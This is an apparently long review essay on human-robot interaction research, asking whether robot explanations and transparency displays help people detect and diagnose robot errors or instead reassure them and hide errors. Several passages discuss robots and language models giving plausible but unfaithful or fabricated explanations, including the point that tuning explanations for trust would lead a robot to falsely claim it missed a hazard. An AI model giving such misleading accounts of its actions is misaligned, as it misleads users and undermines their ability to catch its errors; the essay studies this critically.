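The experiment by Hindemith and colleagues measured how well people could diagnose a known failure, meaning work out why it happened, although the researchers describe their results as an improvement in people's ability to detect errors. People knew about the failures because Johnny announced each one, as did the Fetch robot filmed by LeMasurier and colleagues, and no further successful lessons were mixed in with the failed ones. The researchers asked both what had happened and why, but they analysed only the answers about why, partly because some people had answered the first question too vaguely.

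Johnny also wasn't really at fault. Its software did what its programmers intended, and the person in the video made the mistake each time. Diagnosis is valuable here because the person then knows to turn the cup round or rephrase the sentence. But diagnosing a problem is a different skill from noticing that a robot has put the scissors in the wrong drawer and reported success.

Understanding the mechanism might also help users notice errors the robot doesn't report. Suppose a child peels the marker off the cup and sticks it on a bowl. Johnny will identify the bowl as a cup and detect no error. A user who knows about the markers can predict this mistake, while one who thinks Johnny recognises cups by their shape has no reason to check. This prediction is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

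Some failures were much easier to diagnose than others, regardless of what people had been shown. People explained the marker failure far more often than either of the other two (p below 0.0001 for each). More than half said they had seen the marker problem in the failed lesson itself, whereas for the other two failures people relied more on remembering the successful lesson. Hindemith and colleagues say this is because people already know QR codes and barcodes, and because anyone watching can see which way a marker faces. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both apply to the same failure.

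### Does seeing a robot as humanlike get in the way?

People who explained all three failures rated Johnny 0.81 points less humanlike, on a five-point scale, than people who explained none (p = 0.0159). They also rated it more usable. The two groups had about the same general interest in technology, which suggests that this interest doesn't account for why some people explained more of the failures.

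Hindemith and colleagues take the ratings as further support for their view that social robots shouldn't pretend to have human abilities. However, the evidence is correlational, and people gave the ratings after seeing the failures. Working out that Johnny had rejected "It is a cup" could well make it seem less human. The instruction video could also have lowered the ratings and improved the explanations separately. The experiment never varied how humanlike Johnny looked or behaved, so the claim that a humanlike robot invites the wrong mental model is largely untested here.

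*Robots As Intentional Agents* argues that people can sensibly use what they know about other people to predict an unfamiliar robot, provided they revise their assumptions as they learn what it can actually do. On this account, the risk is that they won't revise them, and a robot could help by giving cues to its mechanical side.

### From explaining failures to completing a task

*Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, a follow-up by Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021), tested whether 81 people could teach a simulated robot three regions of a flat, such as the kitchen. The user had to move an on-screen figure into the robot's view, tell the robot to follow, lead it to the right place and tell it that they had arrived. Everyone first watched a video of about eight minutes on how the robot selects its actions. Some then had a live display of that process, some did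 an exercise in which they programmed the interaction themselves, some had both and some had neither.

Within half an hour, 17 of the 21 people with only the display (81%) taught the robot all three regions, compared with 13 of the 20 people with neither the display nor the exercise (65%). This fits the idea that displays help people who have had some instruction, but the paper reports no statistical test of the difference, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten. Only 12 of the 20 people with both aids succeeded (60%).

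The programming exercise improved people's knowledge of how the robot worked (p = 0.006) but not their success, since only 12 of the 20 people who were given the exercise without the display finished the task. Of the 18 people in the study who failed to teach the robot even one region, 14 were in the two programming groups. Hindemith and colleagues explain that many of these people took too long over the exercise or couldn't complete it. Instruction can also overload people, and it takes time even when it works.

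Across all groups, people who completed the task knew more about the robot than people who didn't (p = 0.027). Hindemith and colleagues conclude that this knowledge made the interaction succeed. That may be right, but they tested knowledge after the task, so people could also have learned how the robot worked by completing it.

The records of the failed attempts support the argument about mental models more directly. Users typed their commands into a window designed to look like WhatsApp and similar messengers, and many of those who failed wrongly expected the robot to always reply, as a chatbot would. Some told it to follow them and led it to the right room, but never gave the second command needed to make it store the location.

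Those who succeeded again rated the robot as less humanlike. The paper gives the p-value as 0.0518 in the text and 0.0158 in a table, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The table's value fits the reported test statistic, so the text probably has two digits swapped. People who rated the robot as more humanlike also found the system more usable (p = 0.0002), even though they were less likely to complete the task. Hindemith and colleagues believe seeing the robot as humanlike harmed performance, but they acknowledge failure might instead have led people to see it that way.

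### Telling people what the robot can understand

Johnny's need for the phrase "This is a cup" looks dated now, but newer robots have different limits that users still need to know about. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, the 2025 comparison of ways to communicate capabilities, a humanoid robot called ARI worked as a waiter and used the language model GPT-4 to produce its replies. It could cope with ordinary conversation but failed to recognise around 10% of what people said, not counting speech that its microphone missed.

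The analysis included 113 people. One version of ARI began by warning people that it might have trouble understanding them and, if so, would ask them to repeat themselves. Another explained a problem only after detecting one, and a baseline version just apologised and carried on. People enjoyed the version with the advance warning more than the baseline (3.93 against 3.34 out of 5), were more willing to use it again, and spoke to it in longer sentences. They did not find it significantly easier to use, nor did they trust its performance significantly more.

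None of this measures whether people noticed errors, but the recordings come close in one respect. When ARI didn't hear somebody, it didn't announce the error, so its silence could mean that it had missed the order or was still processing it. In the lowest-rated interactions, people who had heard the warning repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while people with the baseline robot looked confused and waited. The warning apparently gave people a likely explanation for the silence and a way to respond. The version that explained only problems the robot detected couldn't help in these cases.

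In the same interactions, customers got their complete order in only two cases with the baseline, compared with four with the advance warning and five with explanations after a problem. These are tiny numbers from a selection of the worst cases. The groups also differed in experience. Only 3 of the 37 people who received the warning were entirely unfamiliar with social robots, compared with 11 of 40 in the baseline group and 13 of 36 in the group that got explanations after problems. People who have met such a robot before may know to repeat themselves without being warned.

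### Learning from a robot's wrong turns

Teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask what is wrong with it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this with robot policies, the rules that determine what a robot does in each situation. One of the two simulated robots was a taxi that had to deliver a package. It received a penalty for each move and a larger one for driving through mud, so it would go around the mud if the detour was short enough.

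This kind of knowledge should matter for noticing errors, and especially for avoiding false alarms. A taxi that takes a longer route to avoid mud looks lost to someone who doesn't know how large the penalty for driving through mud is.

All 39 participants watched demonstrations of correct behaviour and then did practice tests. One group predicted the robot's route, and a second also explained each prediction. A third saw a wrong route, usually based on a misconception common among participants in earlier research, and had to explain the mistake before giving the right route. Everyone predicted new routes immediately afterwards, and 30 people returned a day or so later to do it again.

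The wrong examples had no significant effect on the number of correct predictions, how serious people's mistakes were, how much people thought they had learned or how demanding they found the learning. Narayan points out that between the two tests, people who had explained their answers or corrected wrong routes improved slightly, while the others got slightly worse. But this difference was also far from significant (p = 0.590 for correct predictions), and each group had only 8 to 12 people at the second test, so it is weak evidence that the method improves memory.

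The study measures how well people predict, not whether they detect or diagnose errors. The third group did have to diagnose mistakes during practice, but the researchers had already told them that the route was wrong. A small addition to the design, a final test with unlabelled correct and incorrect routes, would show whether practice with wrong examples makes people better at telling the two apart or only readier to call any route wrong.

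### Displays that people can use without instruction

Some displays do help people understand a robot without instruction. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested one with a small tracked robot that searched for people. The display showed the robot's priorities as labelled boxes, such as "Detect Human" and "Sleep", and highlighted whichever was active. Without explaining the display, the researchers asked people what the robot was doing and why, and scored the answers for accuracy out of 6. Among 45 people who watched a video, the average score was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it. Among 55 adults who watched the robot in person at a science centre in Bristol, the average was 1.89 without the display and 3.52 with it.

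This is evidence against the claim that a display is useless until somebody explains the robot. The most likely reason for the different result is that the boxes were labelled with their meaning, whereas Johnny's viewers had to work out what red and green stood for. The questions were also easier in one way, because they were about what the robot was doing in general, not why a particular attempt had failed. A voice may serve the same purpose as a labelled display. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot say aloud which behaviour it had chosen, and people's understanding improved by a comparable amount.

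Wortham and colleagues also found that, among people who watched the robot on video, 65% of those who saw the display thought the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The difference was only borderline significant, and it was much smaller and not significant among people who watched the robot in person. Still, it suggests that people can understand a robot better without seeing it as less like a mind, which complicates the link that Hindemith and colleagues draw between the two.

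A familiar cue can also take the place of instruction. In the study by Krüger and colleagues, people used the mirrored eyes without any explanation, presumably because they already knew how to follow a gaze. Experience with QR codes probably helped people with Johnny's marker. The chat window in the 2021 follow-up was at least as familiar, but it misled people because the robot didn't behave like the chatbots they knew. Familiarity seems to help when the robot works the way the cue suggests.

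Even with a good display, people can misunderstand much of a robot's behaviour. Some people with science or engineering degrees who saw the labelled boxes still thought that Wortham's robot was mapping the room in three dimensions or looking for certain colours. People with the display scored only about 3.5 out of 6 on average, although this was nearly twice the score of those without it.

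## The case that explanations reassure people and hide errors

The museum visitors and Johnny's viewers looked for problems because the researchers had asked them to. An owner at home has other things to do and may stop checking the drawers if the robot gives a sensible reason for everything it does. Some explanations might therefore make people catch fewer errors, as the reassuring reasons did in the worked example.

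This could happen in three ways:

- People watch less. The owner reads a book while the robot tidies and never sees the scissors go into the second drawer.
- People want more evidence before they object. The owner sees it happen, finds it slightly odd and assumes that the robot knows best.
- People accept a plausible reason for a wrong action. The owner hears that the scissors are safer in the second drawer and now thinks they belong there.

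In signal detection terms, watching less lowers sensitivity, because people who aren't looking collect little evidence about any action. Wanting more evidence before calling an action wrong raises the criterion but doesn't change sensitivity. Accepting the robot's reasons lowers sensitivity if they mostly make wrong actions look better, because errors then resemble correct actions. But if the reasons make every action look better by the same amount, people's yes-or-no answers will look just like those of people who have raised their criterion. To tell these two cases apart, an experimenter would have to ask what people now believe, such as where they think the scissors should go.

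### Watching the robot less

In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had 60 people play the video game Snake on a laptop while Cozmo, a small robot on treads, drove across a map about a metre wide beside them. Participants also had to press a button if Cozmo entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on the space map. Each person saw three runs of about a minute: one without an error, one with an early error and one with a late error. Half the people were told only to press the button if Cozmo hit the comets. The other half were also told that Cozmo was programmed to avoid them.

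On the first two maps, people who got the explanation pressed more game keys and lost fewer games than people who didn't. On the third map, the groups were about equal. This pattern was significant for both measures (p = 0.045 and p = 0.014), but direct comparisons between the groups were not significant. Rosenthal and Carter think the explanation mattered less once people knew the robot. But everyone saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map could also have caused the change.

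The explanation probably let people pay more attention to the game at first. It had no significant effect on how quickly they reported the robot's errors. Rosenthal and Carter describe the reports as very fast and accurate, but they don't give the average reporting times or the number of missed errors, although they recorded misses. The explanation could therefore have made people slightly worse at noticing errors. A large effect is unlikely, because people's estimates of how many errors the robot had made were extremely accurate.

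The errors were also easy to catch. Everyone knew which squares to watch for, a glance was enough to see where Cozmo was, and each run contained at most one error. Reassurance would presumably do more harm after a robot has worked well for weeks and its owner has nearly stopped watching it.

The explanation also told people what counted as a mistake. People who didn't get it knew which squares to report, but not that Cozmo should have stayed out of them. After an error, people with the explanation rated the robot as malfunctioning more than either group did after an error-free run. After the same error, people without it gave ratings in between. The same sentence can therefore make people relax and give them a standard for judging the robot. The standard couldn't improve detection here, because both groups already knew when to press the button. At home, an owner who learns that the robot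 is supposed to avoid the rug can recognise an error that would otherwise look like a normal route.

### Making odd behaviour look better

Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, tested how a robot's explanations change people's opinions of its surprising or undesirable behaviour. Every kind of explanation made the behaviour seem more understandable and desirable. Merely stating the action had about the same effect as giving a reason for it, and a causal explanation that combined the two had a larger effect.

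These ratings measure how people judge a robot's behaviour, not whether they detect errors, and undesirable behaviour isn't always an error. A robot might block the television because it is cleaning up a spill, and an explanation that makes this more acceptable prevents a false alarm. But if the robot has misjudged its position, the same improvement in the ratings could mean that people have missed an error.

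The timing that people like best may also be bad for catching errors. In *Tell Me Why (and What)! Self-Explanations for Autonomous Social Robot Behavior*, Stange (2022) reports that explaining undesirable behaviour before it happened had negative effects compared with explaining it afterwards. But users can stop the robot before it acts only if the explanation comes first. Designers who relied on people's ratings of the robot would therefore choose explanations that come too late to prevent the behaviour.

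Some researchers openly want explanations to reassure people. In *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (2023), Stange and Kopp note that users may suspect a robot of erroneous or uncooperative behaviour and accept it less as a result. They propose explanations to reduce this effect. That is sensible when the suspicion is mistaken, but when the robot has made an error, a good explanation should confirm the suspicion.

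The reason a robot gives for a failure can matter a lot to trust, even when the failure is the same. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a virtual teammate led people into a hazard and then explained itself. Saying it had failed to detect the threat repaired every aspect of trustworthiness the researchers measured, whereas saying it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk repaired only people's view of its ability. If designers tuned a robot's explanations to maximise trust, the robot would learn to say it hadn't detected the threat, whether or not that was true.

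### Following a robot for a reason that nobody can check

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used an online simulation to test how a robot's stated reasons affect whether people follow it. The robot first led each person to a meeting room in a pointless figure of eight around some office cubicles. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran left towards an out-of-sight exit, while the robot offered to lead the person to the right. About 60 people saw each of the robot's messages.

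| The robot's message | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| None (group from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it | 22% |
| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is a placebic explanation: it has the form of a reason but gives no relevant information. Nayyar and colleagues suggest that even messages like this make people more likely to follow the robot, but their evidence is weak. After the placebic explanation, 25% of people followed, which was not significantly more than the 22% who followed after the bare invitation or the 12% who followed after no message.

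The claim about the closest exit drew twice as many followers as the bare invitation (p = 0.018). After a strict adjustment for all ten possible comparisons, only its advantage over no message would remain statistically significant, and that comparison relies on the group from the earlier experiment. More detail didn't help in a second experiment. A long message about the building's exits and the robot's camera persuaded 39% of people, compared with 42% for the short version, and people given the long message took about seven seconds longer to get out.

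This experiment measured compliance, not error detection. Why people follow a robot they know to be faulty is a separate question. The two exits were equally far away, so following the robot wasn't a mistake. But the most persuasive reason was misleading because it suggested that the robot's exit was closer, and people in the meeting room couldn't check this before choosing.

### What a one-sided argument does to people's judgement

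The most useful figures on how explanations affect people's judgements of whether an answer is correct come from studies on screens, so they are indirect evidence about robots. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had about 25 people.

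In the table, a hit is a wrong answer that people rejected, and a false alarm is a right answer that they rejected. The hit and false-alarm rates are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper, and $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from those rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
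| An argument for it | 42% | 25% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| The model's full reasoning | 45% | 24% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 48% | 35% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Arguments for and against it | 53% | 32% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Showing people an argument for the answer more than doubled the criterion, and so did showing the full reasoning. People became more reluctant to object to any answer, as the reassurance view predicts. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them. However, sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, also rose, because people rejected far fewer right answers and only slightly fewer wrong ones. Seeing arguments on both sides improved sensitivity about as much without making people more reluctant to object. These estimates are rough because each group judged fewer than a hundred wrong answers, so a gap of five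 or six percentage points in the share they rejected could easily be due to chance.

A robot might make a two-sided argument by saying, "I think the scissors go in the second drawer, but I only saw your hand from the side." The second half gives the weak point that the owner should check.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports a related pattern among 136 people who judged an AI's answers to questions about a text. People who trusted the AI more, and were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to do worse. Half the answers were wrong, though, so distrust helped more than it would with a robot that is usually right.

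Trust doesn't always make people slower to object. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) predicted that people's corrections would depend on their trust in the robot, but found strong evidence for the opposite of several of its predictions. It suggests that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. An explanation that makes a robot seem competent might therefore make its owner quicker to correct it. This is speculative, because the experiment tested the robot's competence and movements, not its explanations.

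### Plausible reasons and real causes

A plausible explanation fits what the listener expects a sensible robot to do, but it may not be faithful to the real cause of the robot's behavior. People usually judge only plausibility because they can't see that cause.

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the cause it gives. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes and attributes this to a fallen tree. If the car still changes lanes when somebody edits the tree out of the camera image, the explanation is not faithful.

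A faithful explanation can still be false about the world. The robot's explanation, "You showed me the second drawer," is false because the owner showed it the top one. It is still faithful because the robot acted on its incorrect record of what the owner showed it.

One common way for a language model to give a plausible reason that isn't the real cause is by narrating the behaviour of a separate system. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that explains an agent's behaviour using only its observed states and actions. The language model has learned from human writing that people put scissors away for safety, so it can offer that reason even if nothing in the robot's program concerns safety. The method reduces this risk by first deriving a decision path from the agent's behaviour and then having the language model put the path into words.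 This led to significantly fewer invented claims than other ways of describing the behaviour to the model, but the path is still inferred from outside the agent.

A language model can also invent facts about the robot itself. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a participant asked a robot whether it was the one they had seen while walking past an archway, and it replied, "Yes, that's likely me." The researchers list this reply among the fabricated details that could mislead people.

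In the other arrangement, one model writes its reasoning and then chooses the action. Foutter and colleagues describe such a model like this:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $z$ is the text and $a$ is the action. The last term, the probability of the action, depends on both the observation and the text. The model can therefore write a good reason but base the action on something else, such as a pattern in the image that the text doesn't mention. Under Foutter and colleagues' strict definition, the text is faithful only if the observation affects the action through the text alone. If the text were faithful in this sense, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" would make the car turn right.

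Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it mostly rewards good actions. Foutter and colleagues compared a driving model before and after such training on 200 examples. The training often improved the planned path even when an annotator judged that the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. They call the link between reasoning and path quality inconclusive, which is fair because the check was small and didn't test whether changing the reasoning text changed the path. They also trained a second model to check whether the scene, the reasoning and the action agree. This can catch many bad explanations, but an explanation that fits the scene and the action may still be a rationalisation.

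Onlookers can easily catch some unfaithful explanations. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a robot model that writes a plan to pick up the soup and then grasps the cream cheese. Anyone who can read the plan and see the gripper will notice the mismatch. An explanation that matches the wrong action is much harder to catch.

### Robots that gave wrong explanations

Few robot experiments have tested wrong explanations directly. In *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures* (Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues, 2024), 74 people watched videos of a Pepper robot failing at household tasks, such as turning on a television when a book partly hid the remote control. Each video came with an explanation that combined speech, a picture of what the robot had detected and a written plan. In the contradictory version, Pepper said it couldn't find the television,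 but the picture showed a box around the television. In another version, the speech and picture had no obvious connection, and a third version was coherent.

People's answers about whether something had gone wrong didn't differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.329), but their answers about whether the explanation was correct did (p < 0.001). Contradictory explanations contributed most to that difference. So there is no sign that bad explanations hid the failures, but this was a weak test of reassurance because every version included an admission that the robot had failed, and 87% of people had already recognised that the task was incomplete. The correctness result is also uncertain. The paper reports a chi-square statistic of 30.75, but the residuals it lists for the same result seem to imply a value below 7, which would not be significant.

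In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 292 people to imagine that a person or a small humanoid robot offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. The person or robot explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends, which could hardly have been true of a robot. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the plausibility of this explanation 5.45 from a person and 2.75 from a robot. The more plausible they found it, the more they trusted whoever made the offer and the more likely they were to accept.

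This suggests that people accept or reject a robot's reasons based on how plausible they sound. They reject a robot's claim that it has eaten with friends but accept a sensible, false reason for choosing a drawer. However, people rated plausibility after deciding about the cookie, and the researchers didn't vary plausibility directly. Some people may have found the story more plausible because they had already accepted the offer.

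Incorrect explanations might also do harm later. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Some got no help, some got an AI's classification, and others got the classification with a correct or incorrect explanation. The AI's classifications were always right, so people had no wrong advice to detect. They then classified more buildings without help.

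On this later test, people who had seen correct explanations got 72.5% right, and those who had seen incorrect ones got 63.3%. Spitzer and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.085 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. People who had seen only the classification scored 65.4%. Those who had received no help scored 51.3%, lower than even the group with incorrect explanations. The clearest sign of harm was that people described the three styles less accurately after incorrect explanations than after the classification alone (54.6% against 62.4%, p = 0.046).

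Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, in which people learn false reasons from an AI whose answers are right. A robot could have the same effect on its owner. Suppose it correctly puts the batteries in the second drawer but says that sharp or dangerous things go there. The owner may remember this rule and see nothing wrong when the robot later puts the scissors there by mistake. The architecture study makes this plausible, but its participants did not have to catch a later error.

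### Explanations that people can check

The main reply to the reassurance view is that it applies to explanations people can't check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's advice only if it lets them verify that advice. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

Bayes' rule shows why checking matters. Let $E$ be what the user finds when comparing the robot's explanation with the scene or with their own memory:

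$$\frac{P(\text{error} \mid E)}{P(\text{correct} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{error})}{P(E \mid \text{correct})} \times \frac{P(\text{error})}{P(\text{correct})}$$

If the robot says "so that nobody gets hurt" whichever drawer it uses, the first fraction on the right is 1, so hearing this shouldn't change the owner's mind, and an owner who feels reassured by it has made a mistake. If the robot says "you showed me the second drawer" and the owner remembers the top one, the fraction is large, because this mismatch rarely occurs when the robot is right.

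For catching errors, an explanation the owner can check may be more useful than one that is faithful but can't be checked. Suppose a robot chooses the second drawer and says, "The top drawer was full." Even if the robot made that up, the owner can open the top drawer and look. If the robot says instead, "My depth estimate favoured the second drawer," that may be the exact cause, but the owner has no way to confirm it.

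*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, 2026) proposes a way to tie explanations more closely to what the robot has recorded. A structured store of the robot's knowledge and experiences supplies the content, and a language model supplies the wording. If the record is wrong, the explanation should be wrong in the same way, which gives the user a chance to notice the error as long as the explanation mentions the detail that is wrong.

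Making explanations more coherent could also hide errors. Pramanick and Rossi (2024), in *Multimodal Coherent Explanation Generation of Robot Failures*, describe a method that detects when a robot's speech and pictures disagree and refines them until they fit together. This should make explanations easier to follow, but the disagreement can be the only visible sign of an error. If the method changes the correct part to match the wrong one, the user loses that sign.

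Even an explanation that can be checked helps only people who check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) studies when people make that effort. According to the summary in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations can reduce overreliance when they are easier to understand, and people engage with them more when good performance earns a higher reward. This fits the robot arm experiment, in which a headset that drew the plan over the real table helped people far more than a monitor they had to navigate. The owner could check a photograph of the scissors in the open drawer in a second, but reading a paragraph about how the robot chose the drawer could take longer than looking in the drawer.

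Rewording an explanation to make it easier to check may not be enough. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a justification helps people tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones, and finds that raising a justification's score requires outside information suited to the subject. For the tidying robot, this information could be the photograph or a recording of the owner's original instruction.

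Sometimes the owner has nothing reliable to check the robot's claims against. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a robot contradicted people's memory of when to take their medication, and making the robot more transparent had no measurable effect on what they decided. A recording of the original instruction might have helped, but a better explanation of the robot's reasoning would still have left them choosing between its claim and their own memory.

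## The case that errors are recognised through conversation with the robot

In the arguments so far, a robot's error exists before anyone looks for it. For example, the scissors are in the wrong drawer, and the owner either notices or doesn't. Errors in conversation are less clear-cut. If the owner says "Put the scissors in the top drawer" and the robot answers "Of course", the robot may have recognised every word or only "scissors". The owner will carry on in either case because the answer fits.

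A fourth view is that people mostly learn whether a robot has understood them from what it does next, and decide immediately whether anything needs fixing. On this view, a display of what the robot heard reveals errors and also changes what people treat as an error, when they do so and how they try to fix it.

### How people find out that someone has misheard them

In research on conversation, "repair" means the ways people deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) draws on work by the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff to describe a common sequence. One person says something, the other person's response shows how they understood it, and the first person can then correct them. For example, if you ask for the stapler and get the tape, you say "no, the stapler".

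Users can recognise a robot's error through conversation only if its response looks wrong. As *Should robots display what they hear?* points out, someone in a noisy room can hear nothing and still laugh after a joke, and nobody will find anything to correct. Robots that mishear also sometimes give replies that fit by luck.

People may be less inclined to question a machine than a person. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a study by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which participants received a conversational program's words either as text or from a person who spoke them aloud. Participants tried to repair misunderstandings less often with the text, and even less often when they knew a program had produced the words.

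By default, a Pepper robot's tablet displays the words its speech recogniser produced, so the speaker can see a mishearing without inferring it from the reply.

### Recording people as they talk to Pepper

In July 2022, Rudaz and Licoppe filmed visitors talking to the robot Pepper at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, a science museum in Paris. They recorded 100 encounters in the entrance hall, where nobody briefed the visitors, and 108 in a laboratory open to the public, where they asked people to talk to Pepper for two to five minutes. One person in each laboratory encounter wore eye-tracking glasses.

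Pepper ran a simple chatbot with scripted answers on 70 broad topics. It treated the person's turn as finished after a fifth of a second of silence, then showed the recognised words on its tablet for three seconds and replied. If it recognised no words, it showed a question mark and said something like "Pardon?". The chatbot used only the recognised words, so the transcript accurately showed what each reply was based on. The tablet stayed blank for some of the laboratory visitors, chosen at random.

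Rudaz and Licoppe first checked whether people looked at the transcript. They measured where 22 people from each group looked in the three seconds after each of their first 20 turns, a minute per person. People with the transcript spent an average of 27 seconds looking at that part of the tablet and 18 looking at the rest of the robot. With a blank tablet, the averages were 6 and 38 seconds. The transcript may therefore make it easier to catch a mishearing and harder to catch a wrong movement, though the study didn't test this.

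People also looked at the transcript slightly more as the conversation went on. The reported slope implies a rise of about five or six percentage points over the 20 turns. But the test treated 1,200 successive 50-millisecond slices as independent. A single glance usually spans several slices, so the evidence for the rise is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The researchers used conversation analysis to study how people used the transcript, and not only whether they looked at it. Analysts film an encounter and write down the words, the pauses to a tenth of a second, and the relevant glances and gestures. They then work through it turn by turn to see how each person treated what had just happened. They judge what an action meant by the response it got. If Pepper lifts an arm and a visitor waves back, the analyst describes a greeting, even if the programmer called that movement something else.

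### A refusal of the wrong request

One laboratory episode begins with a woman talking to Pepper while a man stands behind her. It went like this, translated from French:

1. The woman asked Pepper to look up.
2. The tablet showed a request to clean up. The French verbs, "lever" and "laver", differ by one vowel.
3. Pepper replied, "I do not have this feature."
4. The woman didn't object or repeat herself. She told the man that the robot scared her.
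5. The man said that she wasn't speaking loudly enough and that Pepper had taken "look up" for "clean up".
6. After two seconds of silence, she pointed at the tablet and asked whether it had written "clean up".
7. She then asked Pepper again, stressing the word "look".

Up to the fourth step, the woman had no reason to suspect a mishearing, because a refusal is a plausible reply to a request. Without the transcript, she would probably have left thinking that Pepper couldn't look up, when it had only refused to clean. The transcript showed that Pepper was refusing a different request from the one she had made.

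The man referred to the transcript a few seconds after it had disappeared, so he must have read it before the woman gave any sign of trouble. She changed her mind only after he told her what the transcript had shown. His diagnosis that she was too quiet was a guess, since the transcript showed which word had gone wrong but not why.

### A handshake that may not have been one

In a second episode, a woman asked, "Can I shake your hand?" and the tablet showed "can you close your hand". Pepper raised its left arm, and she reached out to shake hands. It then lowered that arm and raised the other, so she freed her right hand from the object she was holding and tried again, but Pepper's hand was closed in a fist. A man behind her, who had been following the transcripts throughout, then objected that the robot had understood "close the hand".

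People could see that this handshake was going badly without a transcript. The tablet gave the man an explanation and a different account of what had happened. The woman was treating Pepper's movements as a clumsy handshake, while he was saying that it had never been a handshake.

The handshake more or less worked if all it requires is for two hands to meet, but it failed if the robot also has to have recognised the request. Rudaz and Licoppe think the transcript pushes people towards the second standard, so that they begin to care about what is in the robot's "head" as well as what it does. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their recordings whether people were interested in the robot's internal states or in the words on the screen.

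People sometimes reacted to the robot's on-screen transcript of their speech before they had heard its reply. *Public speech recognition transcripts as a configuring parameter in human-agents interactions* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) describes a man who asked Pepper, "What is your job?" The robot's tablet transcribed this as "what is your mel". Pepper had got no further than "I heard" when he threw back his head and turned away, repeating "mel". A woman with him asked the question again, with longer pauses between the words. She pointed at the new transcript and laughed while Pepper was still starting its answer.

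Pepper was already reporting what it had heard, so the man would have learned of the error a moment later anyway. The transcript gave him a small head start, much as the mirrored eyes did for people watching a robot's arm. But when the two visitors acted on the transcript, they stopped listening to Pepper. People who do this can miss a correct reply, because Pepper can still answer correctly when the transcript is slightly wrong.

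### When bystanders explain the error away

A bystander exposed the error in both laboratory episodes, but bystanders can also hide errors. *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) shows this with recordings from the museum hall. Pepper had just explained its name to a family group when a girl laughed. The recogniser couldn't find any words in the sound, so Pepper said "Pardon?". The girl protested that she hadn't said anything. The two people with her replied that she hadn't introduced herself and should, since the robot had. She turned back to Pepper and gave her name.

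The robot had reacted to a laugh as if it were speech, but its reaction came to be treated as a lesson in manners. The conversation made sense from then on, and nobody had any reason to suspect the error.

In another case, a man asked Pepper for a joke and got no answer. His companions explained that the robot hadn't finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. Pepper then told him to say "stop dancing" if he wanted it to stop. He did, and it replied that it couldn't because it wasn't dancing. Everybody laughed, and one companion said the robot was trolling him. The companions came up with explanations that hid the robot's errors without any reassuring wording from a designer.

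Pepper's tablet was on during these episodes, so they don't show what happens without a transcript. In the first episode it displayed an earlier question correctly, and it should have shown a question mark when the girl laughed. The question mark would not have helped, because it could equally mean that the robot was waiting for a child's name or that it had failed to recognise a word. A display can leave an error hidden if it is also consistent with the robot working normally.

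People who saw a transcript should be compared with the laboratory visitors whose tablet stayed blank. In 23 of the 54 recorded encounters with a transcript, people visibly referred to it, and in 9 of those 23 somebody used it to reinterpret what the robot had done. When the tablet was blank, Rudaz and Licoppe found no case in which people had to establish exactly what the robot had heard before they could go on.

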